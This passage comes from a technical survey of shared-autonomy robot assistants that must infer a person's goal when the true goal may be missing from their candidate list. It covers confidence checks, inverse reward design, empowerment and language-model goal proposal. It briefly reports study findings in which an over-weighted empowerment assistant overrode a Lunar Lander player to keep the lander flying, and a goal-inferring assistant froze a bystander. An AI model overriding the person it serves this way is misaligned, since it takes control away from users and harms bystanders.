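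When the goal was on the list, ordinary and confidence-based assistance performed similarly, and both were better than no assistance. On the two tasks whose goals were not listed, people pressed more keys (p = 0.0005) and made larger errors (p = 0.005) with ordinary assistance than with the confidence-based method. Ordinary assistance produced smoother movements on the pouring task, but apparently because it forced people towards the wrong goal and stopped them from pouring.

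On the unlisted tasks, the confidence-based method did about as well as no assistance, which is the best a robot can do by not helping. The match is only approximate for the pouring task, where the statistical test allowed for an error up to 4.5 units larger than with no assistance, compared with 1.4 for the unlisted goal.

Participants then demonstrated each unlisted task five times, and the robot learned a cost function for the task and added it to its list. With the new goal, the robot let people reach the unlisted place with fewer key presses, but it didn't make their movements more accurate or smoother. On the pouring task, it both reduced key presses and made the movement smoother.

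People gave the robot low ratings on the unlisted tasks until it had learned from their demonstrations. Before then, it left them in control as intended, but they didn't find this useful. Most participants had a technical background, and steering a simulated arm with keys is easier than controlling a real one with a joystick. The study is fairly strong evidence that low confidence can prevent harmful help, but it covers only two missing goals, and both required movements quite unlike those for the listed goals.

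### When the missing goal resembles a listed one

Suppose someone moves the kettle to just behind the mug, on the same line from the person's hand. In the version with three possible moves, the person now makes 7 moves left, 2 forward and 1 right, exactly as someone reaching for the mug would. The catch-all has a posterior of 0.005, the mug has a posterior above 0.99, and the best β for the mug is 1, so none of the checks shows that the robot has inferred the wrong goal.

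The version with distances gives the same result. Suppose the kettle is 10 cm beyond the mug. After ten steps the hand has reached the mug with no wasted movement, so confidence in the mug is 10. One more 5 cm step toward the kettle would reduce it to 1, because the hand would have to come back to reach the mug, and the person would regain full control. But by the tenth step the person has only a tenth of the control and the robot's command is to stop at the mug, which makes it hard for the person to take the step that would reveal the robot's mistake.

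The 2020 paper shows that this happens with real people. In the third row of its demonstrations table, people kept the cup away from their body, and from the new starting position some of their paths also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body, which passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than when people really were avoiding the laptop, but it still slightly favoured the wrong explanation.

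Bobu (2020) reports in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of this research, that the method always inferred low confidence when the robot's features couldn't explain the demonstrations. The paths that also avoided the laptop are an exception, because they happened to fit a feature the robot knew. Bobu does call this kind of confusion the method's greatest drawback, and leaves open how much data a robot needs to avoid it.

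More varied observations make it easier to notice that no candidate fits, since a wrong goal is less likely to explain them all. The robot would have noticed its mistake sooner if it had seen people avoid their body from several starting positions. A robot that learns before it acts can collect such data, but one that helps during a single reach can observe only that reach.

A longer list of candidates leaves out fewer goals, but it also makes it harder to notice when the true goal is missing, because some wrong candidate is more likely to fit whatever the person does. At the extreme, "make exactly these ten moves" fits the person's ten moves perfectly, so a robot with that candidate on its list never has low confidence. The check that Milli and colleagues proposed for missing features has the same weakness.

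### When a clumsy person seems to have a new goal

Confidence can also be low when the goal is on the list. Suppose the person wants the mug but has an unsteady hand. After eight steps they have moved 40 cm in total but are only 20 cm closer to the mug, so 30 cm remain. S is 40 + 30 − 50, or 20, the same as for the person who moved straight to the kettle. Confidence in the mug is again 0.38, and the robot gives the person full control.

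Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely noisy user could look like someone with a new goal. This is a serious drawback for an assistive arm, because the robot would withdraw help from the people who find it hardest to steer, and they may need the most help. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help these users but make missing goals harder to detect. A designer could instead set the threshold for each user after watching them reach for objects they have been asked to fetch. That should help if the user's steadiness doesn't vary much from day to day.

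Someone can also be skilful but mistaken. The newspaper reader reached for the plate's position because they thought the mug was there, so the robot would have high confidence that they wanted the plate. A robot that relies on situational confidence will therefore miss some errors in its behavioural model and treat others as missing goals.

### Can the person notice instead?

Some recent systems try to avoid or expose the problem in other ways. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot arm that builds its candidate set from the objects its camera detects instead of a predefined list. A newly placed kettle could then become a candidate without the designer adding it, but an object the camera misses would still be left out. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that the number of possible goals is potentially infinite. Its robot selects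 plausible goals for the current scene, but still assumes that the true goal is one of them.

In an example from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot has inferred with high confidence that the user wants a tissue, but the user has no way of knowing this. If the inference is wrong, the user may not notice until the arm has moved well off course. The paper proposes a robot whose movements are meant to make its inferred goal obvious early, so that the user can correct it sooner.

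At the kitchen table, if the arm swung clearly to the left early on, someone who wants the kettle straight ahead could tell that it was going the wrong way. The early swing would be less useful if the kettle were behind the mug, because the arm would seem to be going the right way until it stopped.

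## What can the assistant do when the goal may be missing?

When a robot detects that its list of possible goals may be incomplete, it can hand control back to the person. But in Zurek and colleagues' study, people then got no help with an unlisted task until they had demonstrated it. The robot can also ask a question, avoid actions that might turn out badly, learn what its list is missing, or help in a way that doesn't depend on the goal.

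### Asking a question

A robot can work out what a question is worth before asking it. The value of information is the result the robot expects if it acts after hearing the answer, minus the result it expects if it acts now:

value of asking = Σ P(answer) · max E[U | answer] − max E[U] − cost of asking

E[U] is an action's average value to the person, and each maximum is taken over the robot's possible actions. In the off-switch game, the robot applies the same rule to the question "May I do this?"

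Suppose the robot asks "mug or plate?" and expects a truthful answer. As before, fetching the right object gains 10 points and fetching the wrong one loses 20.

| Belief in the mug | Best result without asking | Result after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 99.6% | 9.87 | 10 | 0.13 |

Someone who wants the kettle can't answer this question truthfully. If they name the mug to be polite, the robot fetches it and they lose 20 points. At a belief of 50%, a robot that couldn't ask would have waited and done no harm, so for this person the question is worth −20 points, although the robot valued it at 10. More questions like this don't help, because the answers only move probability between the mug and the plate.

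The robot could offer "neither" as a third answer. But if its list contains only the mug and the plate, it gives that answer a probability of zero and calculates no gain from offering it. Suppose instead that it gives a catch-all hypothesis a probability of 5%, and the mug and the plate are equally likely. If someone who wants neither would still name one of them, the two-answer question yields an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5 points. With "neither" available, the average is 9.5, so the extra answer is worth 1 point. This value comes entirely from the catch-all's probability, which the designer had to estimate.

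An answer of "neither" stops the robot from fetching the wrong object but doesn't identify the right one. An open question such as "What would you like?" can identify it, provided the robot can turn the answer into a goal it can plan for. Designers now often use a language model for this step.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Sometimes the robot has nobody to ask and has to act without knowing what its designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward function with certain situations in mind. The written reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but poor evidence in others. The robot should therefore use the written reward to infer the true one, instead of maximizing it as written.

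The method describes each reward as a weighted sum of features and assumes a Boltzmann model of the designer:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Designers are more likely to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over true rewards. If two candidates for the true reward differ only on something absent from training, they explain the written reward equally well. The exact calculation compares every reward the designer might have written and solves a planning problem for each, so the researchers use approximations. One of them treats the training behaviour as the designer's demonstration and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on it.

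The robot then samples some rewards from the posterior and chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across them. Suppose a designer tested a kitchen robot at a table with no kettle on it and wrote a reward that subtracts 1 point per second. In someone's home, the robot can reach the mug fastest by pushing a kettle aside. It samples three rewards, in which pushing the kettle is worth +50, 0 and −50 points.

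| Route | Written reward | Average of the samples | Worst sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past the kettle (2 seconds) | −2 | −2 | −52 |
| Go around it (5 seconds) | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Only the robot that plans for the worst case goes around the kettle. A robot that averages over the samples still pushes it, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out.

In an earlier example, the robot moved the kettle aside because this was worth 3 points whether the person wanted the mug or the plate. Planning for the worst listed goal wouldn't have prevented that, since the worst result was also 3 points. Inverse reward design can prevent it, because the robot never learned in training how people feel about having a kettle moved.

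### The unseen lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. The researchers measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, although lava never appeared in training. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through lava, while the one using inverse reward design reliably avoided it. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 noisy sensor readings whose pattern depended on the type of terrain. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these readings, inverse reward design worked almost as well as in the simple version. When the designer first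 trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, the classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and every robot did much worse.

The method therefore needs features that distinguish unfamiliar things from familiar ones. If a kitchen robot's camera labels every object "mug" or "plate", the robot cannot tell that the kettle is new. The prior must also include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent what the designer wants.

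Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome scores zero. If staying at the start always scores zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. The researchers got the best results when they scored the average behaviour in training as zero, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would go around a giant pot of gold just as it goes around lava. Avoiding unfamiliar objects also does not stop the robot from bringing a familiar mug to someone who wants the kettle.

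Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, applies worst-case planning to models of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that the person moves forward at least half the time, with no assumption about their other moves. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. The truth then only has to lie inside one of the sets, which is much easier to ensure than having the exact truth on a list. But a very wide set can make the agent too cautious to be useful. The basic theory also takes the reward function as given, so it addresses gaps in an assistant's knowledge of the world more directly than gaps in its list of goals.

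### Teaching the robot what it lacks

A robot can also ask the person to teach it the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person pushes a robot arm in a way its known features can't explain. Earlier versions of the arm would have learned little from the push, but this one asks for feature traces, which are movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, the person holds the arm over the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this in several directions and at several heights.

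Each point on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later point. A trace of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, therefore contains 741 comparisons. A neural network learns a function φ that gives every state s a feature value. It allows for slips by assuming that the person puts two states in the right order with probability

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

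The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to adjust the weight and plans a new path. Unlike the answer to "mug or plate?", a trace can reveal something that wasn't on the robot's list.

An expert taught a real robot arm six features, and the learned features improved with more traces. The most complicated feature, which discouraged the arm from hitting two objects or passing between them, had the right general shape but lacked detail. The researchers then set three tasks, each with one missing feature, and compared the method with a neural network that learned rewards from full demonstrations. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001) and led to better movements (p = 0.0001).

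Twelve people new to the method also taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than random ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964). Rewards learned from these features and an expert's corrections were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

This is good evidence that traces are an efficient way to teach a feature the person can already identify. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out what a robot is missing. All the participants had a technical background, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. The researchers also helped the robot by training each feature on either positions or orientations, because learning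 from both together proved difficult. This narrowed down what the missing feature could be.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that the person can teach each feature before the robot learns any reward, without waiting for a push the robot can't explain.

### Adding the kettle to an existing belief

Once the robot has learned about the kettle, it has to give this new candidate some probability. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it never raises a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for people who become aware of a possibility they had never considered. For example, Columbus could weigh the chances of reaching India or sinking on the way, but he couldn't have included the discovery of a new continent. Under their rule, the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion,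 so the odds between the old ones stay the same:

P_new(mug) / P_new(plate) = P_old(mug) / P_old(plate)

Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about how people choose. The main one is that a discovery shouldn't change someone's preference between two options that differ only in what happens under the old possibilities.

After the ten moves, the robot favored the mug over the plate by 224 to 1. The table shows what happens when it adds the kettle as a candidate goal.

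| Probability given to the kettle | Mug | Plate | Odds of mug to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 224 to 1 |
| 50% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 224 to 1 |
| 90% | 10.0% | 0.04% | 224 to 1 |

The rule doesn't determine which row is right. If the kettle is given a probability of 5%, the robot still fetches the mug. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't supply its first prior either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a designer still has to choose a probability.

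To calculate the kettle's final probability instead of guessing it, the robot needs a record of the person's moves. It applies the rule to its starting beliefs, which gives 5% for the kettle and 47.5% each for the mug and the plate, and then uses Bayes' rule to update on the ten moves again. The kettle ends up at about 99.9%, and the odds of mug to plate are still 224 to 1. The designer must also make sure that the new candidate wasn't built to fit the recorded moves, or "make exactly these ten moves" could again come out as the most probable goal.

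The robot should not keep the old odds if the discovery changes how it should interpret the earlier moves. Suppose the hot kettle is in the way of the plate, so people who want the plate first move forward to get around it. The eight forward moves are then much stronger evidence for the plate than before, so the robot should also recalculate the odds between the mug and the plate.

Karni and Vierø (2016) extended the theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Their model assigns such discoveries a probability and a value, the two numbers a catch-all hypothesis needs. These numbers are inferred from a person's choices, so the model doesn't specify which numbers a designer should put into a robot.

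### Helping without a goal

An assistant can also try to increase what the person is able to do, whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a measure called empowerment:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of T actions, and S_T is the state after those actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in T actions.

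Suppose a tray covers the mug, the plate and the kettle, and only a spoon is within reach. The person has one option, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero bits. If the robot removes the tray, the person has four options, and their empowerment rises to log₂ 4, or two bits. The robot therefore removes the tray, even if it doesn't know that the kettle is a possible goal.

Empowerment counts the options open to a person, regardless of which one the person wants. Suppose the kettle is the only object within reach and blocks the mug and the plate. If a robot moves the kettle to a free spot nearby, the number of options rises from one to three. If there is no free spot, the robot can still raise the number to two by taking the kettle away, even if the person wants the kettle.

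Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Each method had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if the person didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

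| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true one. It failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. Listing every square as a candidate didn't prevent this, because an assistant that was unsure of the goal could still block it by mistake.

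The researchers also tested a quicker approximation of empowerment on 20 people playing Lunar Lander. A program helped each player steer but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the program's training rewarded empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't (p < 0.0001), mostly because the lander moved more slowly and steadily. This is good evidence that empowerment can help real people with a difficult control task. It doesn't show that empowerment beats explicit goal inference, because the program trained without empowerment didn't keep a list of possible landing sites.

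When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in Lunar Lander, the program overrode the player and kept the lander in the air, because landing would limit where it could go next.

### Does having more options help people get what they want?

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the person's actions when they behave as they normally do. Under certain assumptions, they prove that it sets a minimum for the person's average reward:

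average reward ≥ (e / β) · √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718 and β is the Boltzmann setting. The person must follow the Boltzmann model, be able to reach every state, and care enough about the distant future. The proof also assumes that possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The result is an average over all those rewards, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person who wants the kettle. Raising the minimum also doesn't always raise the reward itself.

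The researchers tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
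| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Myers and colleagues' method scored highest in every kitchen. However, reward inference did about as well as a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the comparison gives little evidence of how a good reward-inference system would perform. The experiments didn't include real people.

The researchers also warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants, because many important goals involve giving up other options. Having a child limits a family's choice of holidays, for example, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

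### Who else is in the room?

Empowering one person can restrict someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander to the grid. The bystander pursues their own goals, while the assistant serves only the user. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if they have less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

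They generated 400 small grids, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities, and trained both an empowerment assistant and a goal-inferring one.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered by empowerment assistant | Bystander disempowered by goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
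| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two assistants was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's inferred goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, because its calculations already modelled the bystander as moving at random. It caused trouble in other ways, such as pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on that goal.

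These results are a warning about both methods, and overall they are worse for goal inference. The paper's definition counts any loss, so the percentages don't show how much the bystanders lost. All the people were simulated and didn't adapt to being blocked.

The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. In 106 grids where the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each person.

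### Which response fits which problem?

Some responses, but not all, require the robot to first suspect that a goal is missing. Often it can't tell, as when the kettle stood directly behind the mug.

| Response | Must the robot suspect a missing goal? | Where researchers tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question that allows unlisted answers | Yes, or it sees no value in asking | Not tested in the work described here | The person's time |
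| Infer the true reward and plan for bad cases | No, but new things must look new | Simulated grids | Avoids good surprises too |
| Learn a missing feature | Yes | Real arm with an expert, simulator with 12 people | About ten traces per feature |
| Increase empowerment | No | Simulated grids and kitchens, a game with 20 people | Slower help, and resistance to choices that close off options |

If the person wants a kettle behind the mug, an empowerment assistant could clear the way to both objects, while a robot that changes course only when its confidence is low would bring the mug. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. The latter is faster when the list of goals is short and correct. In their grids, switching to empowerment once the goal-inferring assistant got stuck would have moved the block off the true goal. They left this combination for future work, and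 a designer would need a rule for when to switch. The person stopping next to something the robot just put down would be a useful signal.

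## Do language models remove the need for a fixed list of goals?

A designer who might forget a goal can have a language model write the list. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text what people tend to do. Given a description of a table with a mug, a plate and a hot kettle, it may well suggest "pour tea", even though nobody listed that goal. It can also suggest new goals while the person is acting. But at any moment, the robot still chooses among the goals suggested so far.

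### A small set of guesses that changes

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, from September 2026, treats shared autonomy as a particle filter. A particle filter tracks something hidden by keeping a small set of guesses, called particles, and giving each one a weight. New observations change the weights, and new guesses replace weak ones. Here, each particle is a goal in words, such as "open the oven". The robot arm works as follows:

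1. Software detects the objects in the camera image and writes a short description of the scene.
2. A language model reads the description and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. Many copies of the request run in parallel, and each returns one action and one object.
3. The robot groups proposals that mean the same thing and drops any goal that came up only once. The number of times the model proposed a goal sets its starting weight.
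4. For each goal, the robot works out how it would move to help, and compares that motion with the person's joystick command. It multiplies the goal's weight by exp(β · (similarity + 1)), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The similarity is 1 if the two motions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
5. If one goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot adds a little of its own motion towards that goal.
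6. The language model proposes a new set, and the cycle repeats.

Step 4 is the multiply-and-rescale rule from the kitchen table, and it runs many times between one set of proposals and the next. Earlier shared-autonomy systems fit the same scheme but choose the goals only once, at the start. Repeated proposals allow a goal with a probability of zero to join the list, which Bayes' rule can't do. The counts in step 3 also give the new goal a starting weight, which Karni and Vierø's rule leaves to the designer.

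### How the kettle can still go missing

The robot has to decide when it has heard enough proposals. It uses the Good-Turing estimate of coverage, which is the probability that the next proposal will repeat one it has already seen:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals)

The robot stops collecting proposals when coverage reaches 0.95. Suppose the model first proposes the kettle once, then the mug 12 times and the plate 7 times. After these 20 proposals, coverage is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, so the robot stops and removes the kettle from the list of candidates. The mug starts with a weight of 12/19, or 0.63, and the plate with 0.37.

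This coverage refers to the goals the language model would propose, not the goals people have. If 2% of the model's proposals name the kettle, there is a 94% chance that the kettle will appear at most once in 20 proposals and be left out. That chance would be the same even if half the people who sit at this table wanted the kettle.

Once the kettle is off the list, the robot fails in the familiar way, even though it has a check for missing goals. If the person's command points more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every listed goal (a similarity below zero), the robot gives no help, and the language model uses this information in its next proposals. But if the mug is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left, and the plate is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, someone heading straight for the kettle starts with a similarity of 0.8 to both. The similarity doesn't reach zero until the hand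 arrives at the kettle, so the check never helps this person. Because the two goals score equally, the weight of the mug stays at 0.63 and the robot does nothing.

If the mug is only 10 cm to the left, it scores better than the plate. With β at 5, two forward moves of 5 cm raise the mug's weight to 0.92, and the robot starts helping with the wrong goal. This does little harm because the robot contributes only a tenth of the motion. If the person and the robot both command 10 cm a second, the gripper drifts left at about 0.3 cm a second, which the person can easily correct. The researchers kept the robot's share low so that people could always override it, and they also capped each weight at 0.95. These limits protect someone whose goal is missing from the candidates far better than the similarity check does.

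### What happened when people used it

Twelve people steered the robot arm through household tasks in three scenes, with the language model GPT-OSS-120B proposing the goals. The robot had a library of ready-made skills for two scenes. It had none for the third, so it recorded how people did the tasks and used the recordings to write its own skills. On their first attempt, people had to do the whole task themselves. By their third attempt, everyone succeeded. A rival system, SAPS, succeeded about 67% of the time, even though participants told it their goal aloud.

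With this system, people succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered the arm unaided, but they used the joystick for less of that time. Eleven of the 12 participants liked this system best. The study is good evidence that a changing list can reduce people's effort. It is weaker evidence about missing goals, because its measure of correct predictions doesn't separate goals that the model never proposed from goals that it proposed but ranked too low. The researchers also put markers on the objects, so the robot couldn't miss a goal by failing to detect an object such as the kettle.

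### Choosing only from the list

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, to help people steer a two-armed mobile robot. One request asks the model to list the tasks that seem possible in the current scene. Another gives it recent images of the robot's movement and asks which task the person intends, with the instruction "You should only choose from the list of task choices provided!"

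CASPER runs several copies of the second request in parallel, and the robot offers help only if enough of them agree. This reduced wrong predictions, mostly by making the robot wait while the person's movements were still ambiguous. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the list contains only the mug and the plate, every copy could predict the mug when the person wants the kettle. CASPER instead protects against a missing goal in its next step, when the robot says what it plans to do and the person presses a key to accept or refuse.

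Thirteen people tried CASPER on three long tasks, such as taking a jar of pasta from a shelf and pouring it into a container.

| Method | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering without help | 76.4% | 256 seconds |
| Help based on Bayesian inference from distances | 45.0% | 253 seconds |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 219 seconds |

The Bayesian method often chose whatever object the gripper was approaching. GPT-4o did better because it used common sense, such as the fact that people pour pasta into pans, not boxes of sweetener. The same common sense would make it more likely to misjudge an unusual goal, such as moving the jar next to a laptop to make room on the stove.

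Participants in the 2026 particle-filter study were less impressed with CASPER and complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The researchers ran CASPER with GPT-OSS-120B on different tasks, and they were testing it against their own system. Still, CASPER's accuracy evidently depends a good deal on the model and the setting.

Both systems also require each goal to pair an action with an object, so neither could represent the goal of someone doing stretching exercises at the table. CASPER has only eight kinds of action, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet represent finer intentions, such as a precise path or a style of movement.

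### Known recipes and unknown ones

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) measures what an assistant loses without a fixed list of goals by running the same method with and without one. In this method, BALI, a robot helps a cook who states a preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and then starts work. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the cook has said and done, scores them, and drops those that later actions contradict. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and takes the action that best suits the remaining dishes.

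The simulated cook always made one of 30 recipes, which averaged about 23 steps. The researchers wrote down which of 50 preferences, such as "warm" or "breakfast", applied to each recipe. They found 967 pairs of preferences that shared at least one recipe, and ran one trial for each pair. In some tests BALI had the list of 30 recipes, and in others the language model generated the dishes itself. A mistake is an unnecessary step by the robot.

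| What the robot knew | Questions allowed? | Mistakes per recipe | Top guess correct | True dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | No | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| No list (Phi-4-mini) | Yes | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| No list (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Yes | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |
| The 30 recipes | No | 1.92 | 62.5% | 88.9% |
| The 30 recipes | Yes | 1.64 | 64.0% | 90.3% |
| The recipes and many ways to make each | Yes | 0 | 95.0% | 98.0% |

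The tests with a known list used Phi-4-mini, a small model. With that model and with questions allowed, having the list reduced mistakes by 60%, from 4.10 to 1.64. However, the robot without a list named the right dish more often, possibly because a guess in free wording is easier to count as correct than a choice among 30 similar recipes. Mistakes are a better measure of how useful the robot was, because they reflect what it did. Ghose and colleagues also report that without a list but with questions, the last wrong guess came only 6–7% of the way through, which is hard to reconcile with a top guess that was wrong more than 20% of the time.

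They also tested GOOD, an earlier method that infers goals only from conversation. For each candidate goal, a language model role-plays a person with that goal, and the robot updates the goal's probability based on how well the real person's words fit that role. GOOD adds and removes candidates as the conversation goes on. Without a fixed list of goals, its top guess was the right dish 56.7% of the time, about as often as BALI's when BALI asked no questions, but it made 13.4 mistakes per recipe when helping to cook.

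BALI asked about two questions per recipe without a list, and 1.2 with the recipes and the ways to make them. It asks when

H > cost · log n

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the n candidates. Its maximum is log n, so the rule compares the robot's uncertainty, as a share of that maximum, with a penalty for asking that is highest just after a question and then falls. For the robot that favours the mug by 224 to 1, that share is about 4%, so it would ask only if the penalty were close to zero.

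The trials cover the case where the robot isn't given the list of goals but the language model can easily generate every goal on it. The recipes were pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which are familiar to any language model. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. In three small trials with people from the research group, one person asked for "something quick", and the robot started blending before it had fetched all the ingredients.

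### Training a model to propose better goals

A model can also learn to make better proposals. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to watch someone and produce several possible goals, each with a probability q. Nobody had to label the true goals. During training, each set of proposals earned a reward:

reward = Σ q(g) · log[P(actions | g) · P(g)] − Σ q(g) · log q(g)

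The first sum is high when the proposed goals are plausible and explain what the person did. The second is an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from putting all its confidence in one goal too early. For a given set of goals, the best possible q is the ordinary posterior, and the reward then equals

log Σ P(actions | g) · P(g)

This is the logarithm of the sum that Bayes' rule divides by. The sum measures how well the listed goals explain the actions in absolute terms, which is lost when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Training therefore favours lists that contain a good explanation. Leaving out the priors, which are equal here, a list with the mug and the plate scores about −15.5 on the kettle-seeker's ten moves, and a list with the mug and the kettle scores about −6.4. After enough examples like this, the model should learn to suggest the kettle when someone keeps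 moving straight ahead.

Goals like "make exactly these ten moves" also get a high reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of this problem: a goal that includes every item in the house makes almost any action look likely. They use a larger language model to give such goals a low prior. With this prior, their small model helped people finish household tasks 19.1% faster, compared with 17.0% without it.

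After training, the model produces goals and their probabilities directly, without calculating how well the goals explain the person's actions. The probabilities of the goals it names always add up to one. In one test, a person wants to put two of eight coloured blocks together. There are 28 possible pairs, and the model names two of them at each step. The other 26 have zero probability unless the model names them at a later step. In the household test, the model names ten goals, but its instructions limit the task to one of five types, such as setting the table or putting things in the dishwasher. If someone wants to water the plants, their goal is not among the candidates, however well the model has learned.

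### The penalty for helping too early

An assistant that waits until it is sure has little left to do, while one that acts on an early guess may have to undo its work. Zhang and colleagues warn of large penalties for early, wrong help. The penalty is lost time, which appears in their measure of speedup:

speedup = time without help / time with help − 1

Suppose a person needs 60 steps to finish a task alone. If an assistant's help reduces this to 50, the speedup is 20%. If the assistant first carries the wrong plates to the table and the task takes 64 steps, the speedup is −6%. In the household test, a helper that guessed goals at random slowed people down by 2.2%.

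| Model that inferred the goal | Speedup with blocks | Speedup in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| The same kind of model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 17.7% |

Keeping several guesses about the goal was important. A version of MindZero that named only one household goal at a time had a speedup of 10.3%, and a version without the entropy bonus had a speedup of only 5.2%. In the blocks task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing their guesses, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up.

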